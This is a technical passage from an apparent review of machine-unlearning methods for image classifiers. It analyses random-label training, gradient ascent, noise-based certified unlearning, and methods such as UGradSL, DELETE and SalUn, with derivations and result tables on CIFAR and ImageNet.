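The endpoints above assume that the labels keep changing. If the engineer draws each wrong label once and keeps it, the loss for that image is smallest when the model gives the wrong class a probability of 1. In the worked example, after four steps with the same wrong label, the model gives that class a probability of 0.54 and the true class 0.36. If the engineer redraws the label at each step, the true class on average stays the most probable until all the classes are equally probable. A fixed label can therefore seem to make the model forget faster in a test that counts only misclassified images, although it is teaching the model a new wrong answer.

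Large networks are good at learning random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several standard networks from scratch. There was no pattern to learn, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on test images, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and more than a million images, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without new tuning. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

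Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the labels being "fixed and consistent across epochs". At first the labels conflict with everything the network predicts, but it begins to fit them after several passes through the data. Redrawing the labels at every epoch, as Cadet and colleagues do, removes that consistency.

In another of the experiments, only some of the labels were random, which is closer to unlearning with a retain set. The networks still fitted the whole training set perfectly at every level of corruption tested, so having correct labels on most of the data does not prevent a network from memorising the wrong ones. But those networks trained until they had fitted everything, whereas an unlearning run may last only a few epochs. In the original "Random Labels" experiment of Golatkar and colleagues, training on a hundred relabelled images had no visible effect after ten epochs.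 The risk of memorising the wrong labels grows with the length of the run and the weight of the forget set.

Suppose a model that has memorised the fixed wrong labels gives an image's wrong class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. Its loss on the true label is then about 6.8, compared with 0.01 before unlearning and 2.3 for a model that gives every class equal probability. A retrained model would rarely have such a large loss on an ordinary image, so this is over-forgetting, and it happens because the procedure succeeds in minimising its own loss.

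### A random answer when the gradient is near zero

In an appendix to *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) give a different argument for training on wrong answers. Their method combines gradient ascent on an unwanted answer with ordinary training on a random answer to the same prompt, and the argument concerns what the random answer adds. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the unwanted answer and h the gradient of the loss on the random one. To first order, a small change Δθ in the parameters changes the loss on the unwanted answer by g·Δθ.

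With ascent alone, Δθ = ηg, and the loss rises by about η‖g‖². This is never negative, but it is tiny when g is close to zero. With the random answer added, Δθ = η(g − h), and the change is about

η‖g‖² − η g·h.

If h points in the opposite direction to g, the second term is positive and the loss rises faster. Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can continue even when g is small. They hope, but do not prove, that a randomly selected answer will give such an h with some probability.

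Taken literally, the argument doesn't fully solve the problem, because g is still a factor in the new term. If g were exactly zero, the first-order change would be zero whatever the random answer was. The new term still helps because it shrinks in proportion to g rather than to its square. In the ten-class example, ‖g‖² is 0.00011 and −g·h is 0.011, so adding one wrong label makes the predicted rise in the loss 100 times larger.

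For an image classifier the assumption about direction is much safer than Yao and colleagues suggest. In terms of the logits, with true label y and wrong label ỹ,

g·h = Σ_k p_k² − p_y − p_ỹ.

If the true class is the model's top prediction, no p_k exceeds p_y, so the sum of squares is at most p_y and g·h is at most −p_ỹ. The two gradients therefore point in broadly opposite directions for every wrong label. A single wrong label can still be an exception when the gradients are taken with respect to the parameters, because the matrix that links logits to parameters may change the angle between them. The average over wrong labels is exactly opposite to g when the remaining probability is evenly spread, but this is not guaranteed in other cases. Di and colleagues' theorem supporting the addition of wrong labels to gradient ascent also requires a condition on the angle between two directions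 of change.

The guarantee is weaker for language models. The model predicts the first word in both the random and the unwanted answer from the same text. The answers differ in that word, so the model predicts every later word from different text. The formula for g·h therefore applies only to the first word. For later words, whether h opposes g depends on the model and the answers.

The first-order argument also leaves out most of what makes wrong labels effective. It uses only the slope at the starting point, where the loss is almost flat, but the wrong-label gradient keeps a length of about 1 until the model has left the flat region. With the average wrong-label step in the worked example, the approximation predicts that the loss on the true label will rise by 0.011 in the first step. It actually rises by 0.020, and after five steps it has gone from 0.01 to 0.79.

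The learning rates that Yao and colleagues chose give the argument only weak support. On the smallest of their three language models, they used a rate ten times as high for ascent alone as for ascent with random answers, as one would expect if ascent alone started weakly. On the other two models, they used the same rate for both methods.

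## Noise added to gradients or weights

Drawing a label at random makes the gradient random, so random-label unlearning is one of several methods that add noise to a model. The others add Gaussian noise, either to each training update or directly to the weights. Some of these other methods have a mathematical guarantee of forgetting, which random-label unlearning lacks.

### The noise in a random label

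Suppose an engineer draws the label ỹ uniformly from all K classes, and let u be the list that gives every class a probability of 1/K. The gradient with respect to the logits then splits into two parts:

p − e_ỹ = (p − u) + (u − e_ỹ).

The first part is the average random-label gradient, which pulls the model towards equal probabilities and does not depend on the draw. The second part averages to zero over the draws. Its entry is 1/K − 1 for the drawn class and 1/K for each of the others, so its squared length is always

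(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K.

With ten classes, the noise has a length of 0.95 whatever the model predicts. The average part is nearly as long at first, at 0.94, when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. It shrinks to 0.42 when that probability falls to 0.5, and to 0.11 when it falls to 0.2.

The average part produces the directed forgetting because it points the same way on every draw. Over 100 steps small enough that the model's confidence hardly changes, the average parts add up to 100 times a single one, while the random parts largely cancel and add up to only about ten times a single one. If the engineer excludes the true label, the true class's logit falls by the same amount whichever wrong label is drawn, so the noise only affects which wrong class gains.

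An engineer can also remove the noise and keep the direction by using label smoothing, which trains on a softened label instead of a random one. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes label smoothing as "label noise applied in expectation". Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this with a flattened target, which made the model forget a class without random labels.

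Label noise also differs from Gaussian noise in the directions it can push the parameters. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) shows that, for a two-class model at a minimum of its loss, the noise from one example is a random multiple of the gradient of the model's output on that example. With ten classes, one image's label noise can push the parameters in at most nine independent directions, while Gaussian noise pushes each of ResNet-18's about 11 million parameters independently.

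### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues introduced random labels as a baseline for a method now known as Fisher forgetting. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights once and involves no training on either the forget set or the retain set. For each weight w_i,

w_i ← w_i + c F_i^(−1/4) n_i,

where n_i is a standard Gaussian draw, c sets the overall strength, and F_i is the weight's Fisher information. This is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities, measured on the retain set. It is large for weights that strongly affect predictions on retained images. A weight with 10,000 times as much Fisher information as another gets a tenth as much noise.

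The idea is to destroy weights that carry information about the forget set but matter little for the retain set. On CIFAR-10, the models misclassified the following shares of images.

| Data to forget | Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images from one class | Retrained | 19% | 0% | 15% |
| | Random labels | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| | Fisher forgetting | 23% | 8% | 20% |
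| One class | Retrained | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| | Random labels | 88% | 0% | 21% |
| | Fisher forgetting | 100% | 3% | 24% |

On the hundred images to be forgotten, Fisher forgetting came close to the retrained model's error. But the noise also caused errors on images that were not meant to be forgotten, so part of the 23% probably reflects general damage to the model.

Golatkar and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the information left in the weights. For the hundred images, it was about 33,000 nats, or roughly 480 bits per image, while a single bit is enough to reveal whether an image was in the training data. Adding more noise lowers the bound. They show that if equal noise is added to all weights, forgetting becomes total as the noise grows without limit, but the model is then useless.

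### What calibrated noise can guarantee

Noise of the right size can provide (ε, δ)-unlearning, the formal standard that compares the probabilities of getting a given model from unlearning and from retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between those probabilities. The larger can be at most about 1.11 times the smaller at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 148 times at ε = 5. At ε = 1, an observer who starts with even odds on whether a model was unlearned or retrained could become at most 73% sure. The number δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails, and *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes it as an allowance for certain low-probability events.

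The guarantee also covers anything an observer computes from the model, including the result of a membership inference attack. But it applies to the distributions of models that unlearning and retraining produce, not to every pair of models drawn from them. *The Unseen Threat* proves that an unlearned model and a retrained one can still disagree on slightly altered copies of forget-set images.

The simplest way to get the guarantee is to add enough noise to hide any possible difference between the two models. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, describe this baseline. It scales the weights down until their combined length is at most C, then adds Gaussian noise with variance

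8C² ln(1.25/δ)/ε²

to each weight. For ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the standard deviation is 9.7C, so the noise on each single weight is nearly ten times the maximum length of the whole weight vector. Little of the original model could survive that.

Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over T steps of training on the retain set. At each step they cap the length of the gradient and then add Gaussian noise to the update. With a suitably small learning rate, the variance needed at each step is 36C² ln(1/δ)/(ε²T), which shrinks as T grows. The total variance stays the same, but training can repair some of the damage between additions. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, so it applies to deep networks. The same fine-tuning has no formal guarantee without the caps and the noise.

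Random-label unlearning has no proof that the model forgets the data. The existing proofs for methods that add noise to gradients or weights rely on noise in every direction in which the unlearned and retrained models might differ, and label noise covers only a few directions for each image.

### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, use noise both in the original training and in the unlearning. Each step is

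θ ← θ − η∇L + √(2ησ²) w,

where w is a fresh Gaussian draw and σ sets the strength of the noise. If the parameters leave a ball of fixed radius, the algorithm moves them back to its surface. Training continues until the distribution of possible parameters settles. When a deletion request arrives, the engineer removes or replaces the deleted examples and runs the same noisy steps on the updated data. The forget set therefore plays no part in the unlearning updates.

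The analysis measures the gap between the unlearned and retrained distributions with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and converts into ε and δ. If the gap is ε₀ at the start, then after K steps it is at most

ε₀ × e^(−RK/α)

for some positive constant R. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of ε₀/ε. The starting gap for one deleted example shrinks as 1/n² in the number n of training examples, while the gap for retraining generally does not shrink as n grows. This gives unlearning its advantage over retraining on large datasets.

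The guarantee requires a smooth loss, bounded or clipped gradients, and an original model trained with the same kind of noise, so it doesn't apply to models trained in the ordinary way. The theory covers deep networks with smooth activation functions, but Chien and colleagues found the bound for these networks too loose to use in practice.

Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose regularised loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single minimum and its curvature never falls below a fixed positive value. On MNIST, the model had to tell 3s from 8s. On CIFAR-10, it worked from features computed by a ready-made ResNet-18. Forgetting one example took a single noisy step, compared with 10,000 for retraining, and accuracy was similar. Forgetting 100 examples at once with ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps. The comparison probably overstates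 the advantage of unlearning, because retraining started from weights drawn around 1,000, and they chose 10,000 steps to ensure that every method converged.

More noise meant fewer unlearning steps but lower accuracy. In the formulas for the strongly convex case, doubling σ cuts the bound on the starting gap to a quarter, so fewer steps are needed to close it. The decay rate depends on the curvature of the loss and the learning rate, because σ cancels out once the proof's other constant is scaled to match.

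### Which examples need more steps

Langevin unlearning uses one worst-case bound for all examples, so it assumes that an ordinary photograph influenced the model as much as any photograph could. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) replace this bound with a separate privacy loss for each example, computed from the length of the example's gradient at 35 points during training. Examples that repeatedly produced long gradients have a high privacy loss. The bound on the number of noisy steps needed to forget one example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss, so a tenfold increase in the loss adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

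To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They ranked the training examples by privacy loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000 examples each, from easy to hard. Then they fine-tuned on the retain set and counted the epochs until measures such as forget accuracy came within 5% of the retrained model's. Sets with a higher average privacy loss took more epochs.

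The same ordering appeared when Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained and fine-tuned without added noise. So the noise, though needed for the proof, doesn't explain why some examples are harder to forget. The theory is weaker for groups of examples than for single ones. When they computed the available bounds for whole forget sets, the bounds didn't distinguish sets that needed different numbers of steps in practice.

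### VRU: a guarantee that uses the forget set

Earlier certified methods based on gradient steps, including Langevin unlearning, used the forget set only to decide how much noise to add. Gradient ascent and random-label unlearning train on the forget set but have no certified guarantee. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a method called VRU, described in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*.

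Let θ* be the parameters of the original model and r the share of the training data to forget. At each step, VRU draws one retain-set example x_R and one forget-set example x_F and computes

g = ∇ℓ(θ, x_R) − ∇ℓ(θ*, x_R) − (r/(1 − r)) ∇ℓ(θ*, x_F),

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. It then steps against g, with steps that get shorter over the run. The first term is the ordinary retain-set gradient. The other two are a correction, computed at the original model throughout.

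The original model minimizes the loss on all the data, so the average retain-set and forget-set gradients cancel there and the correction averages to zero. The correction therefore leaves the average direction of the step unchanged while reducing the random variation around it. While θ is close to θ*, the first two terms nearly cancel, and the third is small when r is small. On the first step, the first two terms cancel exactly, leaving only gradient ascent on the forget-set example. NegGrad+ also combines ascent and descent, but it needs a tuned weight β, whereas r sets the weight of VRU's ascent term. VRU's average step is also zero at the retrained model, which generally isn't true of NegGrad+.

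After the last step, VRU adds Gaussian noise to the parameters once. Little noise is needed because the steps have already brought the model close to the retrained one. The amount needed shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, and grows with r.

The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss with bounded gradients, and a start from the exact minimum. The speed result is about how many steps it takes to bring the retain-set loss within e of its lowest possible value.

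| Method | Growth in steps as e shrinks |
|---|---|
| VRU | 1/e |
| Adding noise, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 1/e² |
| Retraining from scratch | 1/e |

Halving e doubles the bound on the number of steps for VRU and quadruples it for noise followed by fine-tuning, the best earlier certified method for such losses. VRU's bound also shrinks roughly as r², so forgetting 1% of the data takes about a hundredth of the steps needed for 10%. Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that, for small e and a small enough r, VRU is faster on the hardest losses than any certified gradient method that ignores the forget set. But VRU's bound grows with the number of parameters and with the cube of the ratio between the loss's largest and smallest curvature, so VRU may provably beat retraining only when r is tiny.

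The experiments used logistic regression on a small set of handwritten digits. With computation equal to 10 epochs of retraining, VRU came closer to the lowest possible loss than three forms of retraining and noise followed by fine-tuning, for every forget set tested, from 0.1% to 10% of the data. At 0.1%, its excess loss was nearly 100 times smaller than the other methods'. The privacy setting was loose, though, corresponding to an ε of about 5 if δ is 1/100,000.

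A second experiment compared VRU with retain-only fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB over 5 epochs. VRU had the lowest membership attack accuracy, but most methods were close to 50%, since such simple models memorise little. When the forget set was 10% of the data, VRU had a higher excess loss than the other methods because of the noise it adds at the end. Van Waerebeke and colleagues did not test random labels.

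VRU's guarantee wouldn't hold with random labels, because the gradients cancel at the original model only if the forget set keeps its true labels. VRU may also have little benefit on deep networks. If a network has memorised every example, both gradients in the correction are close to zero, and the update becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

### Noise or direction

Changing the weights directly doesn't require random noise. In *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2024) change each weight in proportion to its Fisher information for the forgotten class divided by that for the remaining classes. Fisher information doesn't show whether to increase or decrease a weight, so they try adding the change to all the weights and subtracting it from all of them, then keep the better model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the remaining classes was 94.4%,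 compared with 93.4% for Fisher forgetting, and they report that their method forgets better and faster than earlier ones. The model must first learn an artificial signal for each class, either during its original training or in a few steps of fine-tuning.

Adding noise first can still help a directed method. In *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, Anjarlekar and Pombra (2025) add a little Gaussian noise to selected weights of a language model before applying an unlearning loss. They argue that a trained model's gradients are too small for unlearning to work well and that the noise counteracts this, and they report that it improves forgetting. Noise is less necessary with random labels, which produce large gradients from the start.

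Random-label unlearning is therefore fast because of the average direction of its updates. Gaussian noise can make a model forget without such a direction, but it also damages retained knowledge. It is mainly useful for hiding the difference that remains after directed training, which makes a formal guarantee possible.

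## Damage to retained performance and ways to reduce it

Wrong labels produce large gradients that make a model forget quickly, but these can also damage its predictions on images it should remember. Zhou and colleagues made ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-100 class by training it on random labels without a retain set. Accuracy on the retained training images fell only from 99.98% to 96.6%, but accuracy on test images from the same 99 classes fell from 77.8% to 67.0%. Measuring accuracy only on retained training images can therefore miss much of the damage, probably because the model has memorised them and keeps classifying them correctly for longer than unseen ones.

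### How one wrong label affects other images

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits as z = Wh, where h is a list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image and W is a matrix of weights. A training step on one relabelled image, with features h and wrong label ỹ, changes W. For a second image with features h′, this changes the logits by

Δz′ = −η (h·h′)(p − e_ỹ),

where p is the first image's list of predicted probabilities. The second image gets the same push as the first, multiplied by the overlap h·h′ between their features.

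Suppose the model gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.99 for cat, and the random draw relabels it as a car. The learning rate is 1, and the features are scaled so that the photograph's overlap with itself is 1. For another cat whose overlap with the photograph is 0.8, the cat logit falls by 0.79 and the car logit rises by about 0.80. For a truck with an overlap of 0.3, the car logit rises by 0.30, which makes the model slightly more likely to mistake the truck for a car. ResNet-18's features are never negative, so no image's logits move in the opposite direction. This formula leaves out the further effects of changes in the earlier layers.

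Gradient ascent also affects other images in this way, but its first step lowers the second cat's logit by only 0.008. Wrong labels thus cause early damage for the same reason they work quickly at first. Redrawing the labels spreads the logit increases over many classes, which protects the boundary between cars and trucks but not the other cat images, because every wrong label lowers the cat logit.

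Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, distinguish features that classes share from features unique to one class. A dinosaur and a wolf look alike in some respects, so suppressing everything the model uses to recognise dinosaurs also makes it worse at recognising wolves. They argue that a method should suppress only the unique features. This is harder when the forget set is scattered across classes, since a forgotten cat image shares nearly all its useful features with the cat images in the retain set.

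### A model of signal and noise

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna analyse the conflict between the two sets in a very small network. Each image belongs to one of two classes and consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal shared by every image in the class, and the others contain random noise specific to that image. In cat photographs, the signal might correspond to the shape of the ears and the noise to the sofa in the background.

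The network has one layer of trainable filters. Tang and Khanna write each filter's weights as their starting values plus κ times the signal and, for each image i, ζ_i times that image's noise. The coefficient κ measures how much the filter has learned about the class, and ζ_i measures how much it has memorised about image i.

With random labels, the signal terms from the two sets cancel. For filters that respond to the signal, the change in κ at each step is proportional to

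Σ_R (1 − p_i) − Σ_F (1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gives the label used in training. Retained images strengthen the signal and relabelled ones weaken it. The noise terms do not cancel, because each ζ_i depends only on its own image's gradient. The network can therefore learn a relabelled cat's wrong label from the sofa, without changing what it knows about ears.

How much the signal weakens depends on the ratio of retained to relabelled images. If the model starts at 0.99 on every true label, each retained image contributes 0.01 towards strengthening the signal, and each relabelled image contributes 0.99 towards weakening it. With nine retained images for every relabelled one, the totals are 0.09 and 0.99, so the signal weakens at first. If the network used only the signal, it would give every image the same probability p for its true class. The signal would then stop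 weakening when 9(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.9, and the model would still classify the retained images correctly. With equal numbers of retained and relabelled images, p would fall to 0.5 and the signal would be gone.

The NegGrad+ loss in the paper is αL_R − (1 − α)L_F, where α is the weight of the retain set. Both the signal terms and the noise terms cancel, so forgetting also interferes with what the network has memorised about individual retained images. Part of this contrast with random-label unlearning may come from how the equations are written, since the random-label equation keeps each image's noise separate and the NegGrad+ equation sums it over the batch. Random noise vectors in high dimensions barely overlap, so one image's noise should have little effect on another's under either method.

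Tang and Khanna prove that the NegGrad+ network keeps learning the signal if

α ≥ n_R/(n_R + n_F),

where n_R and n_F are the sizes of the two sets. When the forget set is a tenth of the data, α must be at least 0.9. The threshold is this high because each batch contains equally many images from both sets, so each forget image appears nine times as often as each retained one. If the signal is also strong enough relative to the noise, the test error becomes small.

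The theorems don't cover random labels, but the cancelling signal terms show that the retain set needs enough weight there too. Pooling the two sets amounts to setting λ = n_R/n_F, which is exactly the ratio at the NegGrad+ threshold. An engineer who pools the data follows the NegGrad+ rule without having to set a weight, but nobody has proved that this rule is right for random labels.

The paper's main subject is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours parameters that tolerate small changes. In the theory, SAM learns the signal faster than ordinary training, so it needs a smaller α. It also memorises less of the retain set's noise, but about as much of the forget set's noise. In the paper's experiments, a variant of SAM modestly improved the trade-off between forgetting and retention in random-label unlearning.

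### Similar labels

Relabelling a cat as a dog should disturb a classifier less than relabelling it as a car. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* uses this idea in a method called Q-MUL. It is designed for quantized networks, which save memory by allowing each weight only a few possible values. At every epoch, Q-MUL runs the forget images through the current model and gives each one the wrong label k that minimises

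|p_k − p_y|,

where p_y is the probability of the true class. As long as the true class is the model's top prediction, this picks the runner-up.

The paper justifies the choice by arguing that the gradient for the similar label points in almost the same direction as the gradient for the true one. But with respect to the logits of a confident model, the two gradients point in almost opposite directions. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the runner-up (the similar label) 0.008 and each of the other eight classes 0.00025, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.99. For a label drawn from the other eight classes, the cosine with the true label's gradient is −0.56.

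A better explanation is that a training step towards the runner-up class goes in almost the same direction as gradient ascent but is much longer. Ascent lowers the true class's score and raises the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the increase goes to the runner-up, such as "dog", and almost none to an unrelated class, such as "car". Training on the runner-up label also mainly raises the runner-up, while training on a random label can raise an unrelated class.

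The rule measures closeness by probability rather than meaning, so an unrelated class can count as the closest later in the run. Once the model assigns a cat image it is being trained to forget 0.90 for dog, 0.02 for cat and 0.015 for car, the class closest to "cat" may be "car".

Q-MUL also reweights the two losses at each epoch so that the forget set and retain set contribute gradients of equal length. The paper reports results for both changes on a 4-bit ResNet-18 made to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-100.

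| Labels | Reweighting | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 74.8% | 100.0% | 72.4% |
| Random | No | 68.5% | 98.9% | 69.5% |
| Similar | No | 69.8% | 92.1% | 68.6% |
| Random | Yes | 73.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| Similar | Yes | 75.7% | 97.9% | 67.3% |

Similar labels raised retain and test accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points each when combined with reweighting, but lowered both without it. Plain random labels preserved more accuracy than the complete method, though the complete method came much closer to the retrained model's forget accuracy. The evidence that similar labels protect retained data is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from quantized networks.

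It is also unclear how similar the new label should be to the original. Wang and colleagues warn that too similar a label can leave the image among its old neighbours, so the model forgets too little. They also object to using the class the model ranks second, because an overconfident model may give most images in a class the same few labels. Their method asks a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, how much the classes resemble one another. It combines the answers with the classifier's predictions to rank the classes by similarity for each image, then picks a label about 30% of the way down the ranking, which for CIFAR-10 is the third most similar class.

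When Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen labels with random ones, retained performance hardly changed. In a test on the CIFAR-100 class "mushroom" with ResNet-18, accuracy on the other classes was 76.0% with random labels and 76.3% with the chosen ones. However, the model trained with random labels still recognised 57% of the mushrooms it was meant to forget, while the other model recognised none. The method also adds a pattern optimised for the new label to each image, so the test did not isolate the effect of the labels.

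### UGradSL: gradient ascent with inverted label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a mixture of that label and equal weights for all K classes:

(1 − a) e_y + (a/K) **1**,

where **1** is a list of ones and a is the smoothing rate. With ten classes and a = 0.1, the true class gets a weight of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. A model trained on such labels becomes less confident. If a is negative, the true class gets a weight above 1 and the others get negative weights. At a = −0.5, the weights are 1.45 and −0.05.

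UGradSL, the method that Di and colleagues propose, applies gradient ascent to labels with a negative smoothing rate. For a batch with equally many retain and forget images, the loss is

L = w L_R − (1 − w) L_F^a,

where L_R is the ordinary retain loss, L_F^a is the forget loss with smoothed labels, and w sets the balance. The minus sign makes the negative weights on the wrong classes positive again, so the model trains towards them. If c = −a(K − 1)/K, the forget term for one image, before the factor 1 − w, is

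−(1 + c) × (loss on the true label) + c × (average loss over the wrong labels).

The first part is gradient ascent, and the second is the average effect of training on random wrong labels. UGradSL is therefore close to NegGrad+ with averaged wrong labels added.

This form shows why smoothing makes ascent faster. If p is the probability of the true class, a step on the forget term with a learning rate of 1 lowers the true class's logit by 1 − p + c. At p = 0.99 and a = −0.5, the logit falls by 0.46, compared with 0.01 for ascent alone and 0.99 for wrong labels alone. The wrong labels account for nearly all of UGradSL's initial decrease. The decrease per step grows to 1.45 as p approaches zero, so UGradSL has no natural stopping point and needs the retain loss and early stopping as much as NegGrad+ does.

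The smoothing rate can differ between images. Di and colleagues want to forget an image less strongly if many retained images resemble it, because the model could plausibly have learned its class from those. The pseudocode in their 2024 preprint doesn't match this aim, probably because a minus sign is missing. It gives images with more close neighbours a larger rate, and the rate is never negative, although the theory requires a negative one. As written, a rate of 0.5 would raise the true class's logit by 0.44 on the first step and strengthen the model's memory of the image.

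The clearest benefit for retained data appeared when ResNet-18 was trained to forget one ImageNet class. Random labels and UGradSL both reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and their results on the remaining classes are shown below.

| Method | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 71.6% | 69.6% | 26.18 |
| Random labels | 62.1% | 62.9% | 1.17 |
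| UGradSL | 76.9% | 65.9% | 0.01 |

UGradSL recovered about 3 of the 6.6 percentage points of test accuracy that random labels lost, and was far faster. Di and colleagues' summary score overstates the difference. They report an average gap from retraining of 16.9 points for random labels, but the four measures behind that score average about 4.1, compared with 2.2 for UGradSL.

UGradSL's advantage over random labels nearly disappeared when a random tenth of CIFAR-10 had to be forgotten. The average gap was 2.0 points for UGradSL and 2.2 for random labels, and random labels preserved more test accuracy, 94.1% against 92.2%. Test accuracy also depends on the goal of the tuning. On CIFAR-100, Di and colleagues tested UGradSL+, a slower version that goes through the whole retain set. Its test accuracy was 61.1% when they tuned it for the strongest possible forgetting and 73.6% when they tuned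 it to match the retrained model, which scored 70.5%.

Di and colleagues presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026, along with a version whose settings are easier to choose. Their theory also includes a privacy guarantee, which limits how much the model's prediction reveals about a forgotten image's label but not how well an attacker can tell that the image was in the training data.

### DELETE: separate losses for forgetting and retention

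Zhou and colleagues start from the target that relabelling sets for the model. Let p be the target probabilities for an image of the forgotten class u, and q the model's current probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p‖q) = KL(p^b‖q^b) + (1 − p_u) KL(p̂‖q̂).

The list p^b has two entries, the probability of class u and the total probability of all other classes. The list p̂ contains the probabilities of the other classes, scaled to add to one, and q^b and q̂ are the corresponding lists for the model. The first part is the forgetting loss, which depends only on how much probability class u gets. The second is the retention loss, which depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

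With a single wrong label r, the target gives class u nothing and class r everything, so the loss becomes

−log(1 − q_u) − log q̂_r.

Suppose a model shown an image of a truck assigns a probability of 0.99 to truck, 0.007 to automobile, 0.002 to ship and 0.0001 to frog, with the rest spread over the other classes. If the random label is "frog", the forgetting loss and the retention loss are each 4.6. Half of the total loss is therefore unrelated to forgetting the truck and arises only because the model has correctly learned that trucks don't look like frogs.

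Training a model to label an example "frog" also trains it to give all the other classes lower probabilities, because the probabilities must add to one. Zhou and colleagues therefore understate the problem when they describe relabelling as leaving the remaining classes without supervision.

Their method, DELETE, uses the rescaled target described earlier, which is the original model's probabilities without the forgotten class. For the truck, the target is 0.7 for automobile, 0.2 for ship and 0.01 for frog. The retention loss starts at zero because the model already divides the remaining probability this way, and grows only if the division changes. The push on the truck logit is 0.99, the same as with any wrong label, so forgetting starts just as fast.

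The method needs only the forget set. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues measured test accuracy on the classes that ResNet-18 was meant to keep.

| Classes to forget | Random labels | DELETE | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| 20 | 59.4% | 79.3% | 80.4% |

The retrained model's accuracy on the retained classes rises as more classes are forgotten, because there are fewer classes left to confuse. Retained accuracy also rises with DELETE, but it falls with random labels. In the one-class test, DELETE even beat the 74.2% reached by fine-tuning on the retain set.

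Setting the forgotten class's probability to exactly zero proved necessary. When Zhou and colleagues left that class a quarter of its original probability before scaling, a model trained on CIFAR-10 still recognised 37% of the class's test images. When they left half, it recognised 77%. Accuracy on the other classes barely changed.

That zero also restricts DELETE to forgetting whole classes, because it would make a model over-forget scattered examples. Forgetting several classes at once is a milder problem, because the method removes only each image's own class from its target. If a model must forget both trucks and automobiles, the target for a truck is still mainly "automobile". This may be one reason why a model made to forget 20 classes still recognised 1.2% of their test images.

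### SalUn: changing only some of the weights

*SalUn* leaves the random labels as they are and limits which weights they can change. Before unlearning starts, the method computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set with its true labels. It then builds a mask m with one entry per weight:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_F/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise.

The default threshold γ is the median, so half of the weights can change. Each training step is then

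θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. L is the usual random-label loss on both sets. The mask covers both parts, so the retain set can repair damage only through the selected weights.

Some later comparisons ran SalUn without the retain loss, which changes the method considerably. In Zhou and colleagues' one-class CIFAR-100 test, SalUn's accuracy on the remaining classes was 74.3% with retain data and 59.7% without it.

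The mask freezes weights with small gradients on the forget set, on the assumption that they store little about it. However, it ignores the retain set, so a weight that matters to all cats can pass the threshold as easily as one that matters only to the forgotten cats. Like gradient ascent, the mask also weights examples unequally, so the images the model has memorised least well largely determine which weights can change.

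The original experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose a random 10% or 50% of the training images to be forgotten. In the table, "judged unseen" is the share of forget images that a membership inference attack classified as not in the training data. The average gap is the mean difference from the retrained model across the four measures.

| Forget set | Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Judged unseen | Average gap |
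|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained model | 94.8% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 12.9% | 0 |
| | Random labels | 92.4% | 99.7% | 92.8% | 37.4% | 7.15 |
| | SalUn | 97.2% | 99.6% | 93.9% | 14.4% | 1.15 |
| 50% | Retrained model | 92.1% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 19.3% | 0 |
| | Random labels | 95.2% | 99.6% | 91.3% | 42.0% | 6.65 |
| | SalUn | 92.3% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 17.0% | 2.65 |

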